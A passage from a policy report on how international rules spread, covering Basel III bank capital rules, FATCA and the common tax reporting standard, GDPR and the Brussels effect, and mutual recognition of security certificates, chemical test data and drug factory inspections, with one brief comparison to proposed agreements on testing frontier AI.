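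They were mostly waiting for the United States. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised the largest banking groups' capital requirements by an estimated 16%, and a 2024 revision cut the figure to 9% for the very largest. In March 2026 they dropped the 2023 version and started again, according to a commentary by the R Street Institute, a think tank, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposal had no start date, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that banks' risk teams struggle to get funding for a project without a deadline. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the rules would be final "shortly" but named no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

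The American text also departs from the Basel one. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the departures modest and said that American law forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings, which the international text uses to weight loans. She described ending banks' use of their own credit-risk models as the largest departure. This change raises American banks' requirements relative to those of their foreign competitors.

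Figures for progress across the whole committee vary with what is counted. At the end of September 2025, the revised rules on credit risk were in force in about 80% of member jurisdictions, and those on market risk in nearly 40%. Only about a third had every revised standard fully in place, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) gives a figure of about 75%, but this includes members that had not yet applied the standards and expected to do so soon.

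Fear of losing business to foreign banks helped speed up the 1988 accord but has delayed Basel III. In 1987 the governments of the two largest international financial centres moved together, and the others had to worry about exclusion. In the 2020s the United States moved late, so the others worried about giving its banks an advantage. The committee's growth to 28 jurisdictions is a less convincing explanation for the delay. Turkey and India, which joined in 2009, are furthest behind, but the delays that matter most to other countries came from founding members. The new rules are also far longer and harder to check than the old ratio, which gives banks' lobbyists many more details to contest.

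### An American penalty for foreign banks

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping American clients hide money from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and paid $780 million. The IRS taxes Americans on their worldwide income, but it could not see accounts abroad unless someone reported them. Congress responded in March 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Under the act, the United States asks foreign banks, funds and some insurers to identify their American customers and report their balances and income each year.

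Congress had no authority over a bank in Bangkok, so it put the penalty on payments leaving the United States. If the bank does not comply and earns $10 million in interest on American bonds, the American institution paying the interest must withhold 30%, or $3 million, for the IRS. This requires no cooperation from foreign courts or governments. A bank could avoid the penalty by giving up American investments, but few banks with international business could do without them.

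Many foreign banks could not legally comply because their own countries' secrecy or data protection laws stopped them from sending customers' details abroad. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom worked with the US Treasury on a solution, a model agreement published in July 2012. Under it, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. The partner government changes its law to make the reporting compulsory, and its banks avoid the penalty. A second model, published that November, lets banks report directly to the IRS, and Switzerland and Japan chose versions of it.

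The United Kingdom signed the first agreement in September 2012, and more than 110 jurisdictions eventually made one. Bilateral deals usually take years to negotiate, but the Treasury offered every country nearly the same text, with an annex for local exemptions. It also promised partners the benefit of any better terms it later gave another country. A government therefore gained little by holding out. Dozens had agreed to terms by 1 July 2014, when the 30% penalty began.

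The agreements produced data faster than the IRS could use it. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it. Many of the records lacked the taxpayer number needed to match them to a tax return.

### From bilateral deals to a common standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers, and their banks were already building the systems to collect it. The G20, a group of large economies, backed automatic exchange of this information in 2013. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its common reporting standard in 2014, borrowing much of it from the first American model agreement.

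Under the standard, a bank in Portugal asks each customer where they are resident for tax. If the answer is Canada, the bank reports the customer's name, tax number, balance and investment income to the Portuguese tax authority, which sends the information to the Canadian authority. Customers' citizenship, the basis of the American system, does not matter.

In October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed a single multilateral agreement in Berlin to exchange tax data, under a convention that had been open to all countries since 2011. A hundred countries negotiating in pairs would need 4,950 agreements. Each government lists the partners it trusts to keep data confidential, and two governments exchange data once they have listed each other. The first 49 jurisdictions exchanged data in September 2017, and about 50 more began in 2018.

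The standard has no withholding tax to enforce it, so governments relied on peer review by the Global Forum, a tax transparency body hosted by the OECD. The Forum asked every member except developing countries without a financial centre to commit to a start date. The EU made participation one of the criteria for its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, first published in December 2017. Being listed could cost a small offshore centre that depends on foreign clients more than exchanging data would.

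### Why the United States stayed outside

The American government says its FATCA agreements already provide for automatic exchange, but the exchange is unequal. A partner with a reciprocal agreement sends the IRS the balances of Americans' accounts and identifies the Americans who control certain companies. In return, it learns about the interest and American dividends that its residents earn in the United States, but not their account balances or who owns a company that holds an account there.

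Equal exchange would require the United States to collect more information from American banks. The agreements commit it to seek equivalent exchange, and the Obama administration asked Congress several times for the necessary powers, but Congress did not grant them. Banks in Florida and Texas, which hold large deposits from Latin America, challenged a much narrower rule on reporting interest in court.

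The United States also had little to gain by joining, since FATCA already gave it the data it wanted. No other country could easily threaten it with a comparable penalty, and the EU has not put the country on its list. The United States, whose market made the system possible, became the largest gap in it, and economists have found signs that some depositors moved money there to avoid the common standard.

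### Conditions for speed

The 1988 accord and the tax rules shared four features. Few parties had to agree at the start, since twelve countries wrote the accord, with two of them pushing it forward, and a single legislature passed FATCA. The consequences of refusing were credible because banks needed access to New York and, in the accord's case, London. Neither needed a new inspectorate, because bank supervisors already examined banks and tax authorities already received reports from them. Officials could check compliance with a calculation or a list of accounts.

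FATCA is better evidence than the Basel accord that penalties can spread a rule, because foreign governments changed their laws to serve another government's purpose. The accord's members mostly wanted stronger banks, though they disagreed about who should bear the cost. Basel III suggests that supervisors and a tradition of cooperation are not enough to spread a rule when it is complicated and the country with the largest market hesitates to adopt it.

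Frontier AI also has few companies to regulate, and some of the 2026 proposals for an agreement on testing refer to financial bodies such as the Basel Committee. But officials cannot recompute an evaluation result from a company's accounts, and in most countries no supervisor has long experience examining developers.

### Rules for countries that did not write them

Countries outside the committee had no vote on the accord, even where it affected them. The 1988 weights favoured members of the OECD. A bank needed no capital for a dollar loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, but needed the full 8% for one to the government of Singapore. Loans of more than a year to banks outside the OECD carried a 100% weight, while shorter ones carried only 20%. This encouraged the short-term lending that foreign banks quickly withdrew in the Asian crisis of 1997.

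FATCA burdened people as well as governments. Some European banks turned away American customers, including "accidental Americans" who were born in the United States and left as small children. Under the common standard, poor countries have to build secure systems before they receive any data. Many have yet to join, although their tax authorities might benefit. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) describes a view that authority over international rules has moved from direct relations between states to forums where other actors share it. Voters in an affected country may find it hard to tell whom to hold responsible.

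Defenders reply that each country adopts the rules through its own institutions and may change them. Bowman said she would question American participation if the committee demanded "blind adherence" from its members. The committee has published its proposals for comment since 1987, and in 2009 it admitted the large emerging economies as members. Common rules can also protect outsiders, since bank failures cross borders and untaxed money leaves poor countries too.

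The reply about consent is stronger for some countries than for others. The United States can rewrite the Basel text to suit its law and wait nine years to apply it. South Korea could not do that in 1997, and a small country whose banks need dollar income could hardly refuse FATCA. Wider membership answers more of the objection, but only for the countries the committee has admitted.

### The three dates

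| Rule | Publication | First legal force | Cross-border reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel accord | July 1988 | 1989, in American rules | End of 1992 for the committee's members, later in the 1990s for most others |
| Last part of Basel III | December 2017 | 1 January 2025 in the EU, earlier in Canada, Japan and China | Not yet |
| FATCA | None, as it began as a law | March 2010, with the penalty from July 2014 | About 2014 |
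| Common reporting standard | 2014 | 1 January 2016, when banks in the EU and elsewhere began collecting the data | September 2017 to 2018 |

The first automatic exchanges of tax data took place about three and a half years after the OECD's text and seven and a half years after the American law that supplied both the model and the pressure for them.

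## Data protection: European law as a global rule

European data protection law has spread with less direct pressure than FATCA, partly because companies found it convenient to follow everywhere and partly because other governments copied it. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, a year-by-year list by the Australian law professor Greenleaf. Many of these laws share principles with voluntary guidelines issued in 1980 by the OECD, which later wrote the tax reporting standard.

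### From guidelines to the GDPR

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and several European countries soon followed. Companies were starting to send records abroad by computer, and governments feared that conflicting privacy laws would block these transfers. International privacy law and trade law therefore developed together, as Chander and Schwartz (2023) point out in *Privacy and/or Trade*.

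A group of government experts led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby drafted common privacy principles, which the OECD's council adopted on 23 September 1980. Under these principles, an organisation should limit the personal data it collects, state why it collects them, keep them secure and let people see and correct their own records. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) allows countries to build the principles into existing laws or base new laws on them, but does not oblige them to do either.

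The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put similar principles into a treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981. Governments that ratify it must write its principles into national law, and countries outside Europe may join. It took effect in October 1985, after five countries, including France and West Germany, had ratified it.

Some EU members still had no data protection law in the early 1990s, and differences between the other members' laws hindered business across borders. A 1995 directive gave all members until October 1998 to pass laws that met a common standard. It also restricted transfers of personal data to non-EU countries that lacked "adequate" protection.

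The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. It replaced the directive on 25 May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The regulation also covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Brazilian online shop that targets customers in Portugal must follow it for those customers, but EU law does not require the shop to do the same for its customers in Brazil.

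### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave the Brussels effect its name. In *Exporting Standards* (2014) she sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet for its rules to spread this way:

1. **A large market.** Leaving the market must cost foreign companies more than adapting to its rules. An EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there, but it changed the practices of Japanese and Korean ones.
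2. **Regulatory capacity.** Regulators need expertise and the power to impose serious costs on companies that break the rules.
3. **Strict rules.** A company that wants a single standard for all its markets has to choose the strictest. Until the 1980s, that was often the American one for consumer and environmental protection.
4. **Targets that cannot move away.** Consumers rarely leave Europe because of a product rule, whereas investors can move their money and shipowners can change flags.
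5. **Products that companies cannot split by market.** It must be impossible, or more trouble than it is worth, to make one version for Europe and a looser one for everyone else.

The first four conditions explain why foreign companies obey EU rules in Europe. In *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's later book, Patrin (2021) recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws. The fifth condition explains why a company would apply the same rules elsewhere.

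Sometimes a company must follow one rule everywhere for legal reasons. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the two American companies could not merge only in the United States. In other cases, separate versions are technically difficult or too expensive. Suppose a photo app could earn an extra $5 million a year by using non-European customers' data in ways the GDPR forbids. The company gains by splitting its service if separate systems cost $3 million a year, but if they cost $6 million, it does better to apply the European rules to everyone. Bradford used Google's difficulty in isolating European data as an example of technical limits, but she expected new technology to make separation easier, which would matter for frontier models as well as websites.

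Bradford calls it the *de facto* Brussels effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide, and the *de jure* Brussels effect when governments copy the rules. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already follows EU rules may lobby its own government to adopt them so that domestic competitors bear the same costs. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for more countries to adopt laws like the GDPR.

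### Adequacy decisions as a lever on foreign law

The EU also has a more direct way to influence foreign law. If the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there from the EU as freely as between member states. Otherwise a company usually has to add contract terms approved by the Commission and check whether the other country's laws would undermine them. An adequacy decision saves a country's exporters and their European customers much of this work.

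The Commission examines the country's privacy law, its regulator, people's access to courts and the government's own access to data. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its law can be worded differently. The Commission consults the EU's data protection authorities and needs the approval of a committee of member states. It must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

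South Korea had a detailed privacy law when it began seeking an adequacy decision in the mid-2010s, but talks stopped twice because its supervisory authority was not independent enough. Ministries held most of the enforcement powers, and the privacy commission mainly advised. In early 2020 the National Assembly changed the law, partly to obtain adequacy, and that August the commission became an independent regulator with powers to investigate and fine. The European Commission adopted the adequacy decision in December 2021. The reform also let companies use data for statistics and research without consent after replacing people's names with codes, which Korean businesses had wanted.

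The United States has kept data flowing without a general federal privacy law. The Commission instead recognised arrangements that American companies could join by promising to follow privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two of them, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance, and a third has been in place since July 2023. Schwartz (2013) saw value in the decentralised way the two sides had made policy under the 1995 directive, and warned that the proposed GDPR threatened it. As with bank capital rules, the country with the largest market had more room to negotiate than others.

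By early 2026 fewer than 20 countries and territories had an adequacy decision, so most countries with privacy laws had not received this reward, though some may still have hoped for it. Adequacy also fits Bradford's theory imperfectly, because the Commission sets it as a condition for governments, whereas she argues that market forces alone are enough.

### What companies did after 2018

Facebook changed its contracts shortly before the GDPR began to apply. Its users outside the United States and Canada, almost 1.9 billion people, had agreements with the company's Irish subsidiary, which would have brought them under the regulation. According to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, new terms left only the 370 million European users with the Irish company and moved about 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to the American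 one. LinkedIn made a similar change.

Facebook said it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere. But the researcher Michael Veale pointed out that the 1.5 billion users would lose the right to complain to Ireland's regulator or sue in Irish courts. A company can therefore offer the same settings worldwide while limiting its legal liability to Europe. Microsoft went further that May and promised to extend the GDPR's main individual rights to all its consumer customers, though European regulators could not enforce this outside Europe.

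Many websites had to decide whether to treat European visitors separately. Of the 500 most popular sites in the United States, 53% were also among the top 500 in at least one EU country, according to *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018). Within the EU, the share of popular sites with cookie notices rose by 16 percentage points between January and late May 2018, to 62%, although their compliance measures varied greatly.

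Researchers have looked for effects outside Europe by counting trackers, pieces of code that record what visitors do, usually for advertising or analytics companies. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares websites and users that the law covers with those it does not. The law reduced trackers by about four per publisher relative to the comparison group. If sites outside the EU had made similar cuts for everyone, this estimate should have risen when the researchers compared only EU users of EU sites with American users of non-EU sites. It fell to about three, which suggests the law had little effect on sites outside its scope.

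Other evidence suggests the law had some effect beyond its legal reach. Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and found that even those outside the law's reach reduced their connections to third-party technology companies in the first months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates a fall in website use. That estimate grew when the researchers removed the comparison sites most likely to have been affected by the law, as it would if some of those sites had also changed.

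By 2026 many sites treated visitors differently depending on their country. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) examined 525 sites that were popular in all the countries it covered. Visitors from Germany and Spain encountered 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average than visitors from countries outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. Many others showed them mainly in the EU, which the researchers call a "Brussels shield" because the law protects Europeans but does little for anyone else.

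These studies measure only what a browser can detect. A company might apply European rules on security or deletion to all its stored data without changing its trackers, and a site that shows everyone a banner may still collect a lot of data. But for online tracking, companies have split the market easily enough to weaken Bradford's fifth condition.

### Copied laws and other causes

The evidence that governments copied Europe is stronger. In *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, Simpson counts data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering more than 6.6 billion people, or about 80% of the world's population. Greenleaf's total of 172 is lower partly because he counts countries. He earlier compared 33 laws outside Europe and found that they contained, on average, seven of ten features that distinguished the European texts from the OECD's weaker guidelines.

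Critics question whether market forces explain the copying. The adoption of first data privacy laws does not appear to have accelerated after the GDPR. Countries have passed them at an average of 5.4 a year since 2020, which is above the average of 3.3 since 1973 but below the rate in the 2010s, when Greenleaf's earlier lists show 62 countries joining, about six a year. About 120 countries already had laws by early 2017. The GDPR cannot have caused those laws, although some governments may have copied its 2012 draft or the older directive. It may have had more influence on revisions of existing laws, which Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* now describes as more important than laws in new countries.

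Governments also had other reasons to legislate. CEPA, a think tank that tracks laws modelled on the GDPR, says many countries share Europe's concerns and some want to keep data flowing with Europe. It lists Albania, which replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 with one explicitly aligned with the GDPR. Albania wants to join the EU, which requires adopting EU law, so its decision is poor evidence that the EU's market leads countries to copy the GDPR. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford accepts other reasons for copying EU rules, including EU technical assistance and the convenience of detailed rules already available in many languages.

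The largest economies outside Europe have copied the GDPR least faithfully. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) includes a case study of data protection that finds limited European influence in China and the United States. China's 2021 privacy law borrows from the GDPR but leaves the state with wide access to data.

Enforcement is another weakness. Ecuador passed its law in 2021 and Indonesia in 2022, but Simpson notes that both countries only recently created agencies to enforce them. India passed its law in 2023 and took more than two years to issue the rules needed to bring it into force. Bradford argues that implementation is easier than it looks, because companies have usually adjusted to EU rules before their governments copy them. That is plausible for an exporter with European customers, but a local hospital or lender in Indonesia had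 no reason to adjust. Enforcement has been uneven in Europe as well. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the largest American technology companies, and critics had accused it of slowness for years before it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

### Europe loosens its own rules

Bradford expected any limits on the EU's regulatory power to come from within the EU. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt more companies from keeping full records of how they process personal data. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that the exemption will cover companies with fewer than 1,000 employees but not high-risk activities. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) adds a turnover limit of €200 million and notes that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, still has to adopt the change. The EU's data protection authorities had welcomed simpler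 record-keeping in EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* (2025) but asked for clarifications.

The European Commission proposed larger changes in November 2025, including a narrower definition of personal data. Member states rejected that definition in their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they did agree to allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and to drop the consent requirement for some cookies. Parliament had not settled its position as of October 2026. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament.

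Countries that copied the GDPR's 2016 text will keep it until their own legislatures change it, much as New Mexico still applies a 1998 boiler standard. Some could end up with stricter written rules than the EU.

### The three dates

Sweden and several other countries already had data protection laws when the OECD published its guidelines in September 1980, so binding rules came before the common text, as they did with boilers. The shared principles first became legally binding in October 1985 through Convention 108, and the EU's deadline for national laws was October 1998.

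The cross-border reach of European data protection law is best dated to 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply to foreign companies serving people in the EU. That was nearly 38 years after the OECD's privacy guidelines but only about two years after the EU adopted the GDPR. By then, more than 120 countries had privacy laws. Companies with European customers could not avoid the regulation, while the United States still has no general federal privacy law.

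## Mutual recognition of test results for security products, chemicals and medicines

South Korea had to reorganise its privacy regulator before the EU would let personal data flow there freely. Mutual recognition requires less of governments because it covers only tests and inspections. They have tried it for computer security products, chemicals, medicines and several other goods. The chemicals system has run since 1981, but some parts of a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States never started working.

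### Who does the test, and against whose rules

Suppose one country tests bicycle helmets by dropping them from 1.5 metres and its neighbour drops them from 2 metres. A manufacturer in the first country that wants to export to the second has to send samples to a laboratory there. If the two countries sign a mutual recognition agreement, the exported helmets must still pass the 2-metre test, but a laboratory at home can do it and the neighbour has to accept its report.

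The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) sets out the usual steps:

1. Each side lists the laws that the agreement covers and names the authorities that may choose laboratories.
2. Those authorities propose laboratories that can test against the other side's rules.
3. The other side has 60 days to accept a laboratory or contest it, and needs documented evidence to contest it.
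4. During a transition period, the two sides compare methods and check each other's work.
5. After the transition, each side accepts the listed laboratories' results without testing again.

The authority that chose a laboratory has to keep auditing it. If the other side loses confidence in a laboratory, joint committees have about 20 days to settle the matter, after which the complaining side can have it suspended. Regulators can still ban or recall any product they find dangerous, even if it is certified, but must explain the decision to the other side within 15 days.

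Unlike a common standard, mutual recognition changes only who may check a product, not what the product has to do. If ten countries require drop tests from ten different heights, recognition lets the manufacturer do all ten at one laboratory, whereas a common standard would require only one test. Recognition is easier to negotiate in one respect, because the countries don't have to agree on a height. The 1998 agreement states explicitly that it does not require either side to accept the other's standards.

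Recognition therefore does little to raise the level of protection. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a group of American and European consumer organisations, made this objection in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001). It also feared that tying two regulators' procedures together would make both harder to improve, and that companies could more easily evade oversight. The power to ban products partly answers the last concern, but a regulator can use it only after learning that something is wrong, and it learns less if it no longer does the inspections.

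### Computer security: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1983 the American government published criteria for judging how far a computer system could be trusted with secrets, known as the Orange Book after the color of its cover. It ranked systems from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required mathematical verification of the design. Government staff did the evaluations, which could take so long that a product was out of date by the time it was rated.

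France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their criteria into a European set in 1991. The European criteria separated which security functions a product has from how thoroughly someone has checked them, which the Orange Book had bundled together. Canada had a third set. A company that sold to several governments could face a separate evaluation for each, so the governments merged their texts into the Common Criteria, first issued in January 1996. ISO published a later version as an international standard in 1999.

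In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor writes a document that states what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. This document often follows a protection profile, a set of requirements that buyers or governments write for one type of product, such as firewalls. A licensed laboratory checks the product against the document. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

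The vendor or the profile also chooses one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL), which fix how deeply the laboratory looks.

| Level | What the laboratory examines |
|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Whether the product behaves as its documents describe |
| EAL 2 | Also the basic design, the developer's own tests and resistance to simple attacks |
| EAL 4 | Also the detailed design, source code and security of the development site |
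| EAL 7 | Also a formal, mathematical treatment of the design |

According to Common Criteria India, the Indian certification scheme, a higher level means more checking of the vendor's claims but does not necessarily mean better security. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL 4 certificate in 2002. The profile it followed assumed that users were cooperative and not determined to break in, and Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in the system for years.

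In the mid-2000s, an EAL 2 evaluation in the United States typically cost somewhat more than $100,000 and took about six months. An EAL 4 evaluation could cost several hundred thousand dollars and take up to two years. Each certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, so a vendor that updates its software needs another, usually smaller, assessment.

### Why governments narrowed the recognition of security certificates

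These costs gave vendors good reason to want one evaluation to count everywhere. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, and 13 countries signed a wider arrangement in May 2000. Members recognised certificates up to EAL 4. More than 30 countries now take part. Some issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as a "certificate consuming" member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

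The members shared a method, but their results were not always comparable. At EAL 4 the criteria specified which kinds of evidence a laboratory had to examine, but left much of the testing to its judgment. Two laboratories could therefore do quite different work on similar firewalls and award the same level. The American scheme moved towards profiles that spell out the tests for each type of product. In September 2012 the arrangement's management committee agreed on a similar approach for all members. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) gives the aim as "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". All members supported the new profiles, but two objected to limiting recognition of other certificates to EAL 2.

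The limit was adopted anyway, and the revised arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's information security office. Members now have to recognise a certificate in full only if it follows a collaborative protection profile, written by an international group of experts, or if it goes no higher than EAL 2, with an optional addition covering how the vendor repairs flaws. A company with an EAL 4 certificate from Germany and no collaborative profile can expect other members to recognise it only up to EAL 2. The arrangement had 26 member nations at the time, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, by the consultancy Corsec.

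This narrowed the arrangement, but governments kept recognition where the checks were simple or where everyone had agreed on the exact tests. Those tests need updating, and in late 2025 the group responsible for disk encryption was taking public comments on changes to individual test steps.

### The exception for secrets, and Europe's own scheme

Mutual recognition has never fully covered products that protect government secrets. The European agreement drawn up by SOG-IS (1999), a group of national security officials, does not require members to recognise a foreign certificate if the product will protect classified information. An earlier text of the worldwide arrangement, on the Common Criteria site, lets members refuse for similar reasons. Under both, members can refuse only for that particular use, so a ministry can reject a foreign firewall for its classified network but must still accept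 the firewall's certificate for its ordinary one.

The exception weakens recognition more than its narrow wording suggests, because it lets defence and intelligence agencies refuse foreign certificates, and they are among the few buyers that insist on certified products.

European countries accept each other's security certificates at higher assurance levels than they accept from other countries. Under a 2010 revision of the SOG-IS agreement, members recognise certificates up to EAL 4 in general, and above that for smart cards and some other hardware, where French, German and Dutch laboratories have long experience and detailed shared attack methods. The EU has since turned this cooperation into law. Its certification scheme, the EUCC, replaces the national schemes and uses the Common Criteria, but with two levels, "substantial" and "high". Certificates have been issued under it since February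 2025 and are valid in every member state. Certification remains voluntary unless another law requires it, but a certificate can give a product a presumption of conformity with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

### A laboratory fraud and the rules that followed

Regulators of chemicals had a more basic worry, that laboratories might invent test results. In 1976 an inspector at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed oddities in a drug study by Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois laboratory that did about a third of American toxicology testing. Investigators found that staff had made up data and replaced dead animals without recording it. A faulty watering system had drowned or chilled many rats, and some bodies were too decomposed to examine. Regulators audited 867 of the laboratory's studies and judged 618 invalid.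 A jury convicted three former managers in 1983.

The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in June 1979. The rules are mainly meant to make studies traceable, and they include little about which tests to do. One named person must direct the study and follow a written plan. Staff must record every observation, such as an animal's death, when they make it. An independent unit inside the laboratory checks the work, and the laboratory keeps the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

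Other countries were writing similar rules and their own testing requirements for new chemicals, so the industry might have to repeat the same animal studies for each market. On 12 May 1981 the OECD's council adopted a binding decision on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, regulators in every other member country must accept the data.

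Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent in Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States, which all ask for a 90-day feeding study in rats. The OECD's guideline calls for at least three dose groups and an untreated control group, each with at least 20 rats, so one study uses at least 80 rats and four separate studies would use at least 320. Under the 1981 decision, the company does one study and submits it to all four countries.

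The regulators have to accept the data but can draw their own conclusions. Japan might set a lower exposure limit than Canada from the same rat study, or ask for another study on a hazard the guideline does not cover. Because the decision leaves these choices to regulators, a government gives up little by joining.

The 1981 decision relied largely on laboratories being honest. In 1989 the OECD required members to set up national authorities that inspect laboratories and audit individual studies, and to accept each other's findings about which laboratories comply. Inspectors from other countries visit each national programme in turn to check whether its inspections are adequate. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join on the same terms since 1997, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done so. China, the largest chemicals producer, had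 not joined by the early 2020s.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its chemicals work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, the OECD surveyed governments and the pesticide, biocide and industrial chemicals industries in April 2018, put the annual savings at €317.9 million, and subtracted €8.8 million in costs. The work also spares about 32,700 animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals. An earlier OECD study, based on data from 2006 to 2008, put the savings at €177 million.

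The OECD was assessing its own programme, and its savings estimate includes shared report formats and computer methods for predicting toxicity as well as data acceptance. The estimate also depends on how many studies companies would otherwise have repeated, which nobody can observe. But even a tenth of the estimated savings would be more than three times the stated costs.

### One agreement, six annexes

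The EU and the United States tried to cover several industries in one mutual recognition agreement. They began negotiating in April 1994, finished the text in June 1997 and signed it in London on 18 May 1998. It entered into force on 1 December that year. Its general part set out the steps described above, and six annexes applied them to particular sectors.

| Annex | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into operation |
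| Electromagnetic compatibility (radio interference) | Came into operation |
| Recreational craft | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | Never came into operation |
| Medical devices | Never left its transition period |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Lapsed after 2001, replaced in 2017, complete for human medicines in 2019 |

The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's list of *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes several that add test laboratories for telecommunications and radio interference. A later, parallel *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and the EEA EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) included only the three annexes that had worked in the U.S.-EU agreement.

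Telecommunications and radio interference were easy cases. Both sides required approval before sale, any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the tests, and a wrong result was more likely to disrupt a phone line than to kill someone. Even so, the negotiators nearly held both sectors up. Under the telecommunications annex, the transition could end only once a representative number of laboratories had been accepted under the electrical safety annex, where agreement was much harder. The joint committee amended the transition terms for both sectors in its second decision, and they went ahead.

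The electrical safety annex offered European exporters much more than American ones. Makers of most electrical goods could certify their own products in Europe, but American workplace rules required approval from a laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency would not let European authorities grant that recognition.

The medical devices annex covered factory inspections and some product evaluations. It relied on private testing bodies, and TACD called it unacceptable to move a regulator's duties to private organisations in another country. The FDA and its partners were still reporting on the transition in December 2002. The trade press article *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile*, in Clinica, attributed the delay to the unfinished formal listing of the testing bodies.

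### Why medicine inspections took until 2019

The medicines annex covered good manufacturing practice, the rules on hygiene, records and quality control in drug factories. American and European inspectors were visiting some of the same plants, and the annex would have let each side use the other's inspection reports. It did not cover the approval of medicines.

Talks had stalled over those reports well before the signing, according to BioWorld. After the signing, the FDA had three years, from December 1998, to judge whether the systems in all 15 member states were equivalent to its own. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the annex had about 30 criteria for equivalence and that the FDA had not worked out how to apply them. The agency expected to spend about $10 million by 2002, including the time of some 125 full-time staff. The two sides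 defined good manufacturing practice differently, so they wrote both definitions into the annex.

The transition period ended on 30 November 2001 with the assessments unfinished, and nobody formally extended it. An overview by the European Commission (2004) records little activity since then, although the Commission had raised the matter with the FDA several times.

Over the next decade, drug production moved to Asia, and the FDA could not keep up. GAO (2008) estimated that the agency inspected about 8% of foreign plants a year, so inspecting each one once would take more than 13 years. It inspected American plants about every 2.7 years. Inspecting well-run European factories left less time for those in China and India, and Europe had more than 1,000 registered sites, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* (2017).

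Trade secrecy was a separate obstacle. An inspection report describes how a company makes its product, and American law restricted what the FDA could share without the company's consent, so European regulators received reports with large parts blacked out. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could show they would protect them, as FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains. The FDA then had to certify each government and obtain a written commitment from each authority.

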